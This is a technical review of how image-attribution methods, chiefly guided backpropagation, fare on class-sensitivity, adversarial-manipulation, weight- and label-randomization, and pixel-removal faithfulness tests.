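The theory holds strictly only for random weights, but anyone with a trained network can check directly whether its maps depend on the class. If a map explains why the network gave "panda" a high score, the map for an unrelated class should look different, because different pixels should matter for that class. And if a change to the image is invisible and doesn't affect the output, the map should stay much the same. Guided backpropagation does badly on both tests, and its main rivals also do badly on the second.

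These tests are useful mainly for catching failures, because meeting the expectations would not make a method faithful. A method that returned new random noise each time would meet the first expectation, and one that returned the photograph itself would meet the second.

### Explaining a different class

In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi changed the unit they started from in several layers, including the last layer of AlexNet. Each unit in that layer is the logit of one class, so changing the unit meant explaining a different class. The maps for different classes hardly differed, whether they used guided backpropagation's rule, DeconvNet or the ordinary gradient.

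They compared the forward record of active ReLUs and pooling positions to the phase of a Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves. Each wave has a phase, which gives its position, and an amplitude, which gives its strength. An image rebuilt from the right phases and random amplitudes still shows its edges. The forward record likewise contains where the filters responded but not how strongly, and this is enough to redraw the outlines whichever logit the backward signal starts from.

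Maps that ignore the class can still help find objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi took 4,276 photographs with outlined foreground objects, computed a map for the highest logit in each, and gave the map to a standard program that cuts objects out of their background. They scored each result by its overlap with the true object, as a percentage of the total area the two covered. With AlexNet, guided backpropagation's rule scored 55.6%, the gradient map 57.1% and DeconvNet 48.3%. A fixed blob, independent of the photograph, scored 46.3%. The maps helped find objects even though 230 of the 445 object categories were not among the classes in the network's training data, so it had no correct class to choose for them.

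Nie and colleagues measured how much maps change with the class, instead of comparing them by eye. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they picked two classes at random, computed a map for each, and took the L2 distance between the maps. The average distance was much larger for gradient maps than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet maps, both in a trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights. In the trained network, guided backpropagation maps differed even less between classes than DeconvNet maps did. They concluded that what makes guided backpropagation's maps cleaner also makes them less sensitive to class.

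One weakness of the L2 distance is that noise scores well. For two maps of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so identical maps are 0 apart and two unrelated noise maps are about 1.41 apart. In a random network, the gradient map's high score is correct, because each logit depends on the pixels in a way unrelated to the others. But a method that output random noise regardless of the network would score just as well.

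All-zero maps can distort the average too. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) describes a version of the test with two fixed classes. For Deep Taylor Decomposition, one of the methods that the rank-1 theorem covers, the two maps were identical on some images and far apart on others. The large distances arose because the method returned a map of zeros when a class had a negative logit. They make the method look class-sensitive on average, although the maps reflect little more than the sign of the logit.

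Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, compared the map for the true class with the map for a random class on 200 ImageNet images. They measured similarity with SSIM, which compares local patterns. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods whose backward signals converge, which they say include guided backpropagation, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. The methods split the same way on ResNet-50. Even 0.8 is rather high for a comparison with a random class, so some of the methods that did better still produce much the same map for both classes.

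How much a result means also depends on which classes are compared. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, proposed correlating the maps for the most and least likely classes. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) explains that a network seldom relies on the same features for both, so a faithful method should give very different maps. Using this comparison, Khakzar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 for guided backpropagation and 0.44 for the gradient map.

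*CASE* (2025) makes a harder comparison: it measures what share of the most salient pixels the maps for the two highest-scoring classes have in common. A method passes if the median share is significantly below 50%. That threshold is debatable, because the top two classes are often closely related and even faithful maps may overlap.

The studies disagree about how much the gradient map changes with the class. Mahendran and Vedaldi saw little change, while Nie and colleagues saw a large one. Both could be right, because Mahendran and Vedaldi judged by eye which object the map picked out, whereas the L2 distance compares individual pixels and is affected by every change in the noise. A correlation of 0.44 is consistent with the map's general location staying the same while its detail varies. Rebuffi and colleagues also found that the features of networks trained on ImageNet become less class-specific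 towards the input. Any pixel-level map may therefore have limited sensitivity to the class, with guided backpropagation an extreme case.

### Class information hidden by rescaling

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, dispute the claim that guided maps carry no class information. They adapted a VGG-16 to PASCAL VOC 2012, where many photographs show several kinds of object, and computed a guided map for each class present. They reduced each map to two values per pixel and compared the maps in pairs. The maps in every pair agreed on nearly all pixels, which supports the earlier findings.

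Gu and Tresp averaged the values in each map before rescaling and expressed the difference between two averages as a fraction of the larger one. This fraction ranged from 0 to 0.8, but rescaling the maps for display hides the difference.

However, a difference in averages is weak evidence. If one map were identical to another but five times as bright, the fraction would be 0.8, even though both maps would highlight the same pixels in the same proportions. Gu and Tresp's next step is more convincing. They divided each map by its total, separately for each colour, and subtracted one class's map from the other's. The division removes differences in overall brightness, so anything left is a difference in pattern. For a photograph of a dog, the remaining difference was concentrated on the head.

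Guided maps therefore contain some class information. But the class-specific part is small, as the correlation of 0.99 also suggests, and a user looking at a single map cannot separate it from the rest.

### Photographs with one object

The method had been in use for years before these tests, and Sixt and colleagues suggest why few people noticed the problem. Nobody knows what a correct map looks like, so it is easy to blame the network for a strange one. The standard datasets, including ImageNet, also typically show one object per image. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, a map that outlines the foreground object looks just like a map that shows the evidence for "dog". Users can tell the two apart only by computing a map for another class, and they have little reason to do that when the image contains no object of that class.

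Sixt and colleagues tested layer-wise relevance propagation with the z⁺ rule on a photograph of a cat and a dog, computing VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". The two maps looked the same, and the L1 norm of their difference (the sum of absolute differences) was 0.000371. Methods built on the true gradient distinguish classes better, but they can also fail. In a similar test in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image, highlighted both the dog and the cat when the class was "tiger cat".

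Sixt and colleagues also partly defend class-insensitive methods, arguing that insensitivity to class may not matter much when an image contains evidence for only one class. Their example is layer-wise relevance propagation, used on brain scans to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease. Small local features are enough to predict the disease, and because it affects the whole brain, no other part of the scan is evidence for a different class.

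This is a reasonable defence if the user only wants to know which features the network detected. It is less useful to a doctor who doubts the diagnosis. A healthy brain also has edges and folds, and a class-insensitive map will highlight them. If the network wrongly reports disease, the map can't separate tissue that raised the score from tissue that lowered it. The defence also requires the user to already know that the image contains no conflicting evidence, but users often want the map to show them whether it does.

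### A new decision about the same picture

Another way to change the predicted class is to alter the image too slightly for a person to notice. Nie and colleagues did this to a photograph of a panda with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value by the same tiny amount, up or down, whichever increases the network's error. Each change has a negligible effect alone, but together they led a trained VGG-16 to classify the photograph as a busby, a tall fur hat.

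Nie and colleagues then computed maps for both versions. The predicted class and the pattern of active units had changed, but the pixels barely had. They therefore expected a class-sensitive map to change drastically and a map that copies the image to stay nearly the same. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps hardly changed.

The guided map therefore showed a panda as the explanation for "busby". Gu and Tresp hold that an explanation should reflect the decision the network made, so they reject the argument that a good method should still find the object after an attack. A similar argument could be made for this map, since the panda is still in the image and the network presumably mistook part of it for a hat.

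The change in the gradient map is harder to interpret because gradient maps can change sharply after a tiny change in the image even when the class stays the same, as in the two-pixel network. The experiment has no control, such as random noise of the same strength that doesn't change the prediction, so it can't separate this instability from sensitivity to the class. It also uses only one image.

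Gu and Tresp's results also suggest that the panda test doesn't distinguish guided backpropagation from other methods. They attacked ImageNet images in three ways, including the fast gradient sign method, and compared the map for the class predicted before the attack with the map for the class predicted after it. The two maps looked the same for every existing method they tried, and visibly different only for their own subtraction method. The tests with two classes on one unaltered image are better evidence, because the image and the record of active units stay fixed and only the class varies.

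### A new map for the same decision

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered images so that the map changed completely while the network's output stayed nearly constant. In one example, a photograph of a dog still looks like a dog to people, and the network still classifies it as one, but its map is that of a cat. In another, the map shows a written message that the explanation has been manipulated.

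The procedure starts with an image x and a target map t, taken from an unrelated photograph. Let h be the function that turns an image into a map, and g the network's output. Gradient descent then adjusts a copy x′ of the image to make this sum small:

‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

The first term pulls the map towards the target and the second holds the output in place, with γ setting the balance between them.

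ReLUs cause a technical difficulty. A gradient map or guided map depends on the image only through which units are active and which positions win in max-pooling. It is constant until one of these flips, and then it jumps. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent gets no direction. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced each ReLU during the search with a smooth approximation called softplus:

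softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

The larger β is, the closer this comes to a ReLU. After the search they put the ReLUs back and tested the altered image on the original network.

One attack altered images so that their attribution maps would resemble target maps. It was tested on VGG-16 against six methods, including guided backpropagation and the gradient map, with 100 images for each. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. By three measures of similarity, the new maps closely resembled their targets and the altered images closely resembled the originals. The attack also worked on three other networks, but the measurements there are for the gradient map, so the evidence on guided backpropagation comes from VGG-16.

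This result counts against the view that guided backpropagation only copies the image. A tiny change in the pixels produces only a tiny change in the output of a simple edge detector. If such a change can turn the guided map of a dog into the map of a cat, the map must also depend on the network. The likely explanation is that the copying arguments describe what happens when many units are active for unrelated reasons, whereas the attack searches for the few pixel changes that flip a useful combination of units. Ordinary images would almost never flip such a combination by chance.

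A guided map can depend on the network without being faithful to its decision, though. A perturbation that changed the predicted class from "panda" to "busby" left the guided map almost unchanged, while one that left the output almost unchanged produced a different map. A manipulated gradient map is still the exact derivative at the altered image, but a guided map doesn't have that guarantee of accuracy.

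The attack is also a worst case, because for guided backpropagation it takes 1,500 steps of gradient descent with full access to the network. It is therefore weak evidence of how often maps are misleading in normal use. It matters more where someone has a motive to manipulate an explanation, or where a user such as a doctor relies on the map as a check.

### Curvature and smoothing

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the attack geometrically. All images that give the winning class the same output form a surface in the space of possible images, much as points at the same height form a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so if a short step along the surface turns the gradient sharply, the surface must be strongly curved there.

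When you walk along a circle, the perpendicular turns by an angle in radians equal to the distance times the curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius. Walking a distance of 0.1 turns it by about half a degree on a circle with radius 10, and by 57 degrees on a circle with radius 0.1.

Their theorem extends this to networks that use softplus. Let n(p) be the gradient at image p, scaled to length 1, and let d be the distance between two images p and q along the surface. Then, as long as the gradient does not come too close to zero,

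‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d ≤ βC · d

where λ is the strongest curvature in the region and C depends on the network's weights. A ReLU corresponds to an infinite β. Its surfaces consist of flat pieces that meet at sharp kinks, and the bound then gives no protection at all. The distance d can also be much longer than the straight line between the two images, so nearly identical images can have very different maps.

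The proof covers only the gradient map, and a guided map is not perpendicular to these surfaces. Dombrowski and colleagues left a theory for other backward rules to future work, but they expected a similar result because all six methods behaved similarly in their experiments.

As a remedy, the theorem suggests computing the map with softplus and a small β, around 1, while the network that makes the decisions keeps its ReLUs. In the two-pixel network with ReLUs, dimming the second pixel from 0.7 to 0.6 makes the guided map for class A jump from (1, 0) to (2, −3). With softplus and β = 1, the third unit switches on gradually, and the same dimming moves the guided map only from (1.36, −1.43) to (1.43, −1.65).

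Dombrowski and colleagues found that lowering β on a manipulated image brought back the original map for all six methods. They could still attack the smoothed maps directly, but for every method the resulting maps resembled their targets less than before. SmoothGrad gave similar protection. For a network with one layer, they proved that smoothing with softplus equals SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies and a particular kind of noise. Softplus needs one forward and backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

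A NeurIPS reviewer (2019) asked whether a smoothed map still explains the original network, since it comes from a network with different activation functions. In the two-pixel example, with the second pixel at 0.7, the ordinary guided map gives that pixel zero and the smoothed map gives it −1.43, because softplus includes the contribution of a unit that is close to switching on. This may be useful, but it describes nearby images rather than the image itself. Smoothing also leaves the backward ReLU in place, so there is no reason to expect it to restore the class information that guided backpropagation discards.

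## Experiments that randomize the weights or the labels

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so if an attribution map stays the same when we replace them with random numbers, the map can't have shown what the network learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues built a widely used test on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Guided backpropagation appeared to fail it completely, partly because of a bug in their code. Randomizing the early layers does change guided maps, but randomizing only the last layers, which turn features into a decision about the class, hardly changes them.

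### Random weights from the top down

The gradient map of a linear model is its list of weights, so changing the weights changes the map. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether maps from other attribution methods on deep networks also change with the weights. They ran this weight randomization test in two ways. In the cascading version, they randomized the top layer's weights and recomputed the map, then did the same for each layer below in turn, leaving the layers above it random. In the independent version, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights everywhere else, to see which layers a map depends on.

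Their main network was Inception v3, a deep convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which they randomized in 17 blocks. They also trained a small convolutional network and a fully connected one on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and weights from a uniform distribution gave the same results.

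The experiments compared maps using rank correlation with and without absolute values, and on ImageNet also SSIM and histograms of gradients. To check these measures, the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images were compared with random noise. The average score on each of the four measures was within 0.002 of zero, so a clearly positive score means that two maps have something in common.

The gradient maps and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed when the weights did. The published guided backpropagation maps did not change in any of the networks, however many layers were random, and neither did the Guided Grad-CAM maps. Randomizing single layers also left both kinds of map almost unchanged.

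The result for Integrated Gradients depended on the measure. This method adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two. For a photograph of a bird, this multiplication kept the bird's outline visible in the map after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and the rank correlation of absolute values reflected the similarity to the original map. When the signs, which came from the network, were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

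The two-pixel network shows why the top layer has little influence on a guided map. For the input (2, 1), only the hidden units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are active. If we replace the output weights with random values v₁, v₂ and v₃, the gradient map becomes (v₁, v₂), which can point in any direction. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive values, so whatever the output weights are, its map is either zero or points in a direction between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Randomizing the hidden layer's weights can move the map outside that range, because the map is a weighted sum of the hidden units' weight vectors.

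### Networks trained on shuffled labels

Nobody needs to explain the decisions of a network with random weights, so Adebayo and colleagues also tested networks trained on images with shuffled labels. They trained each network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network can only memorize the label of each training image, and it does no better than chance on new images. The researchers give the example of CT scans labeled with diagnoses. If a map stays the same when the network is trained on randomly reassigned diagnoses, it didn't explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

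The label randomization test used MNIST and Fashion MNIST, and compared maps of the same test images from networks trained on true and shuffled labels. Gradient maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly, but for a handwritten zero, the network trained on shuffled labels still gave a map with positive values across most of the digit. Someone who saw only that map could easily have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

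The label randomization test is weaker evidence against guided backpropagation than the weight randomization test. The background of an MNIST image is uniformly black, so even a network that memorizes random labels has to tell images apart by their strokes. A faithful map of that network would probably highlight the digit too.

### Comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with attribution maps for Inception v3 and found that guided backpropagation and its variants resembled it most. For these methods, the map of a photograph also looked much like the map of the same photograph with everything except its edges set to zero. The researchers warn of confirmation bias, because edges often fall on the object and a viewer who sees the outline of a bird may take it as the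 reason for the answer "bird".

To explain the edges in attribution maps, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" analysed a network with a single 3-by-3 filter whose output is the sum of its ReLU activations. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that touch the pixel, counting only positions where the unit is active. In an area of even brightness, neighbouring positions are all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same value. Near an edge, only some positions are active, so the value changes.

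The same thing happens in one dimension. Suppose the filter (−1, 1) slides along a row of pixels with the values 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3. The unit is active only at the step from 1 to 3, and the gradient map is 0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0, which marks the edge. All output weights in this network are 1, so the backward ReLU removes nothing and guided backpropagation gives the same map.

Guided backpropagation is therefore not the only method whose maps show edges. The methods produce different maps only when the output weights have mixed signs, as they do in any real classifier, because the backward ReLU then has negative signals to remove.

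### A bug, and what survives it

When Sixt and colleagues repeated the weight randomization test in 2020, their guided backpropagation maps differed from the published ones. They confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps unchanged even when the early layers were random. In hindsight, the published maps were implausible because a guided map is a sum of first-layer filters placed over the image, so randomizing those filters must change at least the map's fine detail.

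The 2018 paper's claim that the maps show "no change regardless of model degradation" is therefore wrong. One of the paper's most striking examples uses an X-ray from a challenge to estimate children's ages from their bones. The guided maps from a trained Inception v4 and from one with entirely random weights are virtually indistinguishable. Sixt and colleagues do not discuss this example, but the bug may have affected it, because the random network's early layers were random too.

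Sixt and colleagues randomized VGG-16 and ResNet-50 from the last layer to the first and tested attribution methods on 200 ImageNet images. Randomizing only the last layer of VGG-16 did not change the guided backpropagation maps. As they randomized more layers, the methods split into the same two groups as when they had changed the class. The SSIM stayed close to 1 in one group, even with random convolutional layers, while the maps changed in the other. They conclude that a method that ignores the last layer cannot faithfully explain the network's prediction.

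Nie and colleagues had found much the same in 2018 using VGG-16 networks with partly trained weights. They kept the trained weights up to a chosen layer and randomized every later layer, which amounts to stopping a cascade partway. The more convolutional layers had trained weights, the more background disappeared from the guided map of a cat. Once all the convolutional layers had trained weights, the map looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers above them were random or trained.

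They also randomized single layers of the trained network, and the map changed more when the random layer was earlier. A random first layer made the map blurry. A random layer in the third of the five convolutional groups gave a clean map that kept much of the background, and one in the fifth group gave a clean map without the background. They showed maps of only one photograph and took no measurements, but the results agree with the larger experiment by Sixt and colleagues and with what we would expect from the mathematics.

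Guided maps therefore depend on the filters, especially the early ones. They depend very little on whether the fully connected layers have trained or random weights, although Zheng and colleagues found that deleting most of those weights spoils the maps.

### Tasks on which guided backpropagation passes

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that ordinary datasets make the test unfair. An MNIST image contains a digit and nothing else. If a random network represents its input reasonably well, its map may highlight the digit, and the correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit too. The two maps then agree through no fault of the attribution method. ImageNet may have the same problem, since its photographs usually show one centred object that matches the label.

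They express this as confounding, the problem that arises when a third factor affects both a supposed cause and its effect. The cause here is the choice between a trained and a random network, and the effect is the map. The task affects both, because it determines the trained weights and also which images researchers use for the test. The standard remedy is to compare trained and random networks within each task and then average over tasks:

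Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

S(x; M) is the attribution map of image x for network M. Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of task t given image x. The original test covers only ordinary tasks. Yona and Greenfeld see no reason to restrict it this way if the aim is to rule out an attribution method altogether.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that a random one would not single out. In one task, they cut away half of the digit in half of the MNIST images and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. Even on whole digits, which were ordinary MNIST images, this network's guided map differed clearly from a random network's.

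In another experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify the addition and another the digit, both to 99% accuracy. Each network's guided map highlighted the object that its task depended on, even though both networks saw the same kind of image.

The most realistic task used small ImageNet photographs. Yona and Greenfeld divided ten classes into two groups of five. One group included espresso and banana, and the other included baboon and payphone. Each image contained one photograph from each group, in random order, and its label was the class of the photograph from the espresso group. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18, which is smaller than ResNet-50, until it labelled 77% of test pairs correctly. Its guided maps had positive values only on the relevant photograph. The maps from a ResNet-18 with random weights, and from one trained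 on ImageNet but not on the pairs, covered both photographs.

The gradient map passed all these tests as well. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the sanity checks give no reason to prefer it to guided backpropagation. They also suggest that the checks may be so easy to pass that they don't distinguish between methods, and that researchers should compare methods task by task.

These experiments show that guided maps can reflect what a network has learned. They report example maps rather than similarity scores, but the differences on the purpose-built tasks are large enough to see. The findings are also consistent with the results on partly trained networks. A network that never needs to recognize a baboon can learn filters that don't respond to baboons, and guided backpropagation shows what the filters respond to.

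The experiments do not test the last layer, though. Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with fully random ones and with one trained for a different purpose, so the early layers could differ too. None of their tasks required one network to recognize both objects and distinguish them in its final layers, where guided backpropagation loses information. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has to do this, so a user who wants to know why it answered "espresso" for a picture that also contains a baboon can't rely on the maps from the paired task.

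### What random top layers preserve

Another objection to weight randomization tests is that a faithful map should not change completely when the top layers become random. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) began by showing that two kinds of test disagree. Using 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, including ResNet-50, they replaced the 30 patches that each map ranked highest with blurred copies. The better a map identifies what the network uses, the more this should lower the network's score for the class. Guided backpropagation did substantially better on this test than the gradient map, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, although it does worse than all three under weight randomization.

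Layer-wise relevance propagation showed the same contrast. Most of the paper's researchers had helped introduce that method, which explains why they took the contradiction seriously, but their arguments don't depend on their stake in it.

Randomizing a network's upper layers leaves a lower part φ with its trained weights and an upper part g with random ones. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, no version of g can respond to it either, so a faithful map must give that pixel a value near zero both before and after randomization. In a VGG-16 whose layers above the twelfth were random, relevance maps still left out the surface of a lake and the grass of a golf course, and marked the outline of a fish.

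They also prove that random weights tend to preserve the importance of large activations. Suppose a unit receives L large activations and S small ones, and every large one is at least K times as big as every small one. The unit's weights are random, with mean zero. If the large activations together contribute a positive amount, the probability that the small ones contribute at least as much is no more than

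1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K · √(L/S))

With K = 10 and equal numbers of large and small activations, this probability is about 3%. It rises to about 10% when there are ten times as many small activations as large ones. A region that strongly excites the lower layers will therefore usually matter to the output even when the upper layers are random. Binder and colleagues calculated these probabilities from the actual activations of three trained networks and found them rather low.

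Networks with shortcuts preserve even more when a layer is randomized. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer in the last block of a ResNet-34, the logits for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals. The shortcut carries the block's input around the random layer, so much of the output does not depend on the new weights. A faithful map should change very little if the network's outputs do.

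These arguments show that low similarity should not be the goal of a cascade, and that a faithful method may score worse than a noisy one. They defend guided backpropagation much less well when only the last layer is random. In VGG-16 and ResNet-50, no shortcut connection bypasses that layer. The lower layers still determine which regions are active, so a faithful map can highlight the same regions as before. But random output weights give each feature a random sign, so about half of the features that counted for a class should now count against it, and a faithful signed map has to show this. Binder and colleagues themselves say that the problems are worse with absolute values and that researchers should compare signed maps.

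Guided backpropagation can be good at finding influential patches, and so do well when they are blurred, while still ignoring the last layer. In a photograph with one object, a map that outlines the object whatever the class will highlight patches that matter to the highest-scoring class. Binder and colleagues also acknowledge that blurring produces unnatural images and that altering the photographs in a different way would give different scores.

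### Measuring similarity when maps are noisy

The similarity measures cause a separate problem. For a small window of two maps, A and B, the SSIM is

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is the average value in the window and σ² the variance. The covariance σ_AB is positive if the two maps tend to be high in the same places, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Binder and colleagues prove that, for fixed averages and covariances that are not negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. Pure noise achieves this without any information about the network.

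Suppose two maps with values between 0 and 1 have the same average and a variance of 0.04, and C₂ has its usual value of 0.0009. Their SSIM is about 0.01 if they are unrelated and about 0.51 if their correlation is 0.5. A noisy method therefore gets nearly the best possible score on the weight randomization test whatever happens to the weights. Gradient maps of deep ReLU networks are statistically similar to noise, so the test favours them. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference.

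SSIM can also overstate the similarity of clean maps. If both maps are nearly flat in a window, with a variance of 0.0001, the SSIM is about 0.82 even when their variations are unrelated, because the constant C₂ outweighs the variances. Guided maps leave much of the background flat, so part of their high SSIM may come from areas with almost nothing to compare.

How researchers scale the maps is also important. Adebayo and colleagues scale each map by its extreme values, which a single unusual pixel can determine. Binder and colleagues instead divide each map by the square root of its average squared value. This keeps zero in place, which matters because a value of zero means the pixel contributes nothing.

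Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested how much such choices affect the result for Integrated Gradients. They computed it with and without the final multiplication by the input while randomizing an Inception network from the top. Without the multiplication, the maps looked random from the third step onwards, and the SSIM was about half as high as with it. Rank correlation differed little between the two versions, falling to near zero for both after the first step. Whether Integrated Gradients passes the test can therefore depend on the multiplication and the similarity measure.

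The result also depended on the kind of data. Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the experiment with BERT, a language model they had trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. Both versions of Integrated Gradients changed at once. For text, the method produces many values per word, which users add up into one score. Positive and negative values cancel in the sum, which removes most of the multiplication's effect.

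Multiplication by the input cannot explain why guided backpropagation fails, because the method does not use it. Kokhlikyan and colleagues note that it fails because it modifies the gradients on the backward pass. They ran eight methods on images without the multiplication, and all those that leave the backward gradients unmodified were sensitive to the weights.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed two repairs to the test in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and also described them in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). To reduce noise in the maps, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) adds random noise to the image 50 times, averages the resulting maps, and compares the averages for the trained and randomized networks. It also randomizes from the bottom up, so that strong activations from trained early layers don't remain.

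Hedström and colleagues tried this on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with seven attribution methods. The SSIM of gradient-based methods rose strongly, as expected if noise had kept it low, while that of guided backpropagation barely changed. But the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for only about a tenth of that gap. Some noise probably remains after 50 samples, but using up to 300 changed the scores little.

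Randomizing the layers from the bottom up can't show whether a guided backpropagation map depends on the trained last layer. The maps depend on the early layers, so they should change soon after randomization begins. By the time randomization reaches the last layer, all the lower layers are already random.

Efficient MPRT, the other repair, does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the values of a map into bins and computes the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of values in bin i. The entropy is low if most values fall into one bin and high if they are spread evenly. The score is the relative increase in entropy when all the weights become random:

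(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

A random network does not clearly favor any class, so Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful map to be less orderly after randomization and the score to be positive. For example, if 90% of the values are in one of two bins before randomization and 50% afterwards, the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69 and the score is about 1.1.

This avoids the bias of SSIM and needs only one randomized network. But entropy ignores where the values are, so a map keeps the same entropy if we shuffle all its pixels. Guided backpropagation could also pass the test for the wrong reason. Nie and colleagues found that in a random VGG-16 it reproduces fine details of the photograph that the trained network filters out. Those details could spread the map's values over more bins, and the score would then rise because the map had become a more complete copy of the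 image.

### Maps that change without becoming faithful

As with the tests that change the class, a method can pass the weight randomization test without being faithful. For example, a program that drew the network's weights as a pattern of dots and used that as its map would pass.

Real methods can pass almost as trivially. Sixt and colleagues noticed that randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map for Deep Taylor Decomposition and layer-wise relevance propagation with the z⁺ rule. Under a signed rank correlation, this would be the largest possible change, although the pattern is the same. To avoid treating the reversal as sensitivity, they calculated SSIM both with and without reversing the sign and kept the higher value.

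They found a subtler case in a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that uses two rules. The rule for the fully connected layers keeps negative signals, and the rule for the convolutional layers gives more weight to positive contributions. On VGG-16, the maps changed when the fully connected layers were randomized, so the method passed the test. But mostly the brightness of broad regions changed. Within each region, the maps still showed the same edges and textures, because signals from different classes become alike as they pass down through the convolutional layers.

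## Experiments that remove pixels or plant a known answer

A map can change with the network's weights and still highlight pixels that the network hardly uses. Researchers can test this directly by removing the highlighted pixels and measuring how the output changes. They also build cases in which they already know which pixels can matter, and compare the map with those pixels. Guided backpropagation's results in these experiments range from worse than random to nearly perfect, mostly because the experiments measure different things.

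### Deletion and insertion

Fel's doctoral thesis on explaining vision networks, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), defines the usual measures. A deletion test replaces pixels with a fixed value such as black, starting with those ranked highest in the map, and records the network's score for the class after each step. The result is the area under the curve of these scores. A small area is good, because the score should fall quickly if the top-ranked pixels matter. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

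Deletion and insertion can rank the same two maps in opposite orders. Suppose a network's score rises by 1 if pixel 1 or pixel 2 (or both) is bright, and by another 0.1 if pixel 3 is bright. One map ranks the pixels 1, 2, 3 and another ranks them 1, 3, 2. During deletion, the scores are 1.1, 1.1, 0.1 and 0 for the first map and 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 0 for the second, so the first does better because the area under its curve is smaller. During insertion, the scores are 0, 1, 1 and 1.1 for the first map and 0, 1, 1.1 and 1.1 for the second, so the second does better because its area is larger. The first map loses on insertion because pixel 2 adds nothing once pixel 1 is bright. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often redundant in this way.

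Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible between any two of three common criteria. The first measures the effect of removing the selected features, the second measures the effect of keeping only those features, and the third, infidelity, compares the change in output that an attribution predicts with the change that occurs. They conclude that the choice of test is not neutral, and that researchers should justify it by what the explanation claims about the model and what its users need.

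The scores also vary between networks and datasets, so a score on one network is a poor guide to the score on another. *DeepFaith* (2025) compares explanation methods on ten faithfulness measures, including deletion and insertion. On three combinations of dataset and network, guided backpropagation had average ranks of 6.5, 7.6 and 12.3, and its deletion area ranged from 0.307 to 0.660.

A more basic problem is that the altered images look unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall because the removed pixels held important information, or because the network was never trained on photographs full of grey dots. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the second effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from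 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still held most of the information, and most of the original fall came from their unfamiliar look.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues built their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), on this observation. They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the modified images. They did this training five times for each method and level. If the top-ranked pixels are informative, the new networks should be less accurate than networks trained after random removal.

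The first test of retraining used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. Inputs were removed in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Accuracy fell early when the model was not retrained, which made the worst ranking look good. When the model was retrained, accuracy held until 75% of the inputs were gone and removal reached the informative ones.

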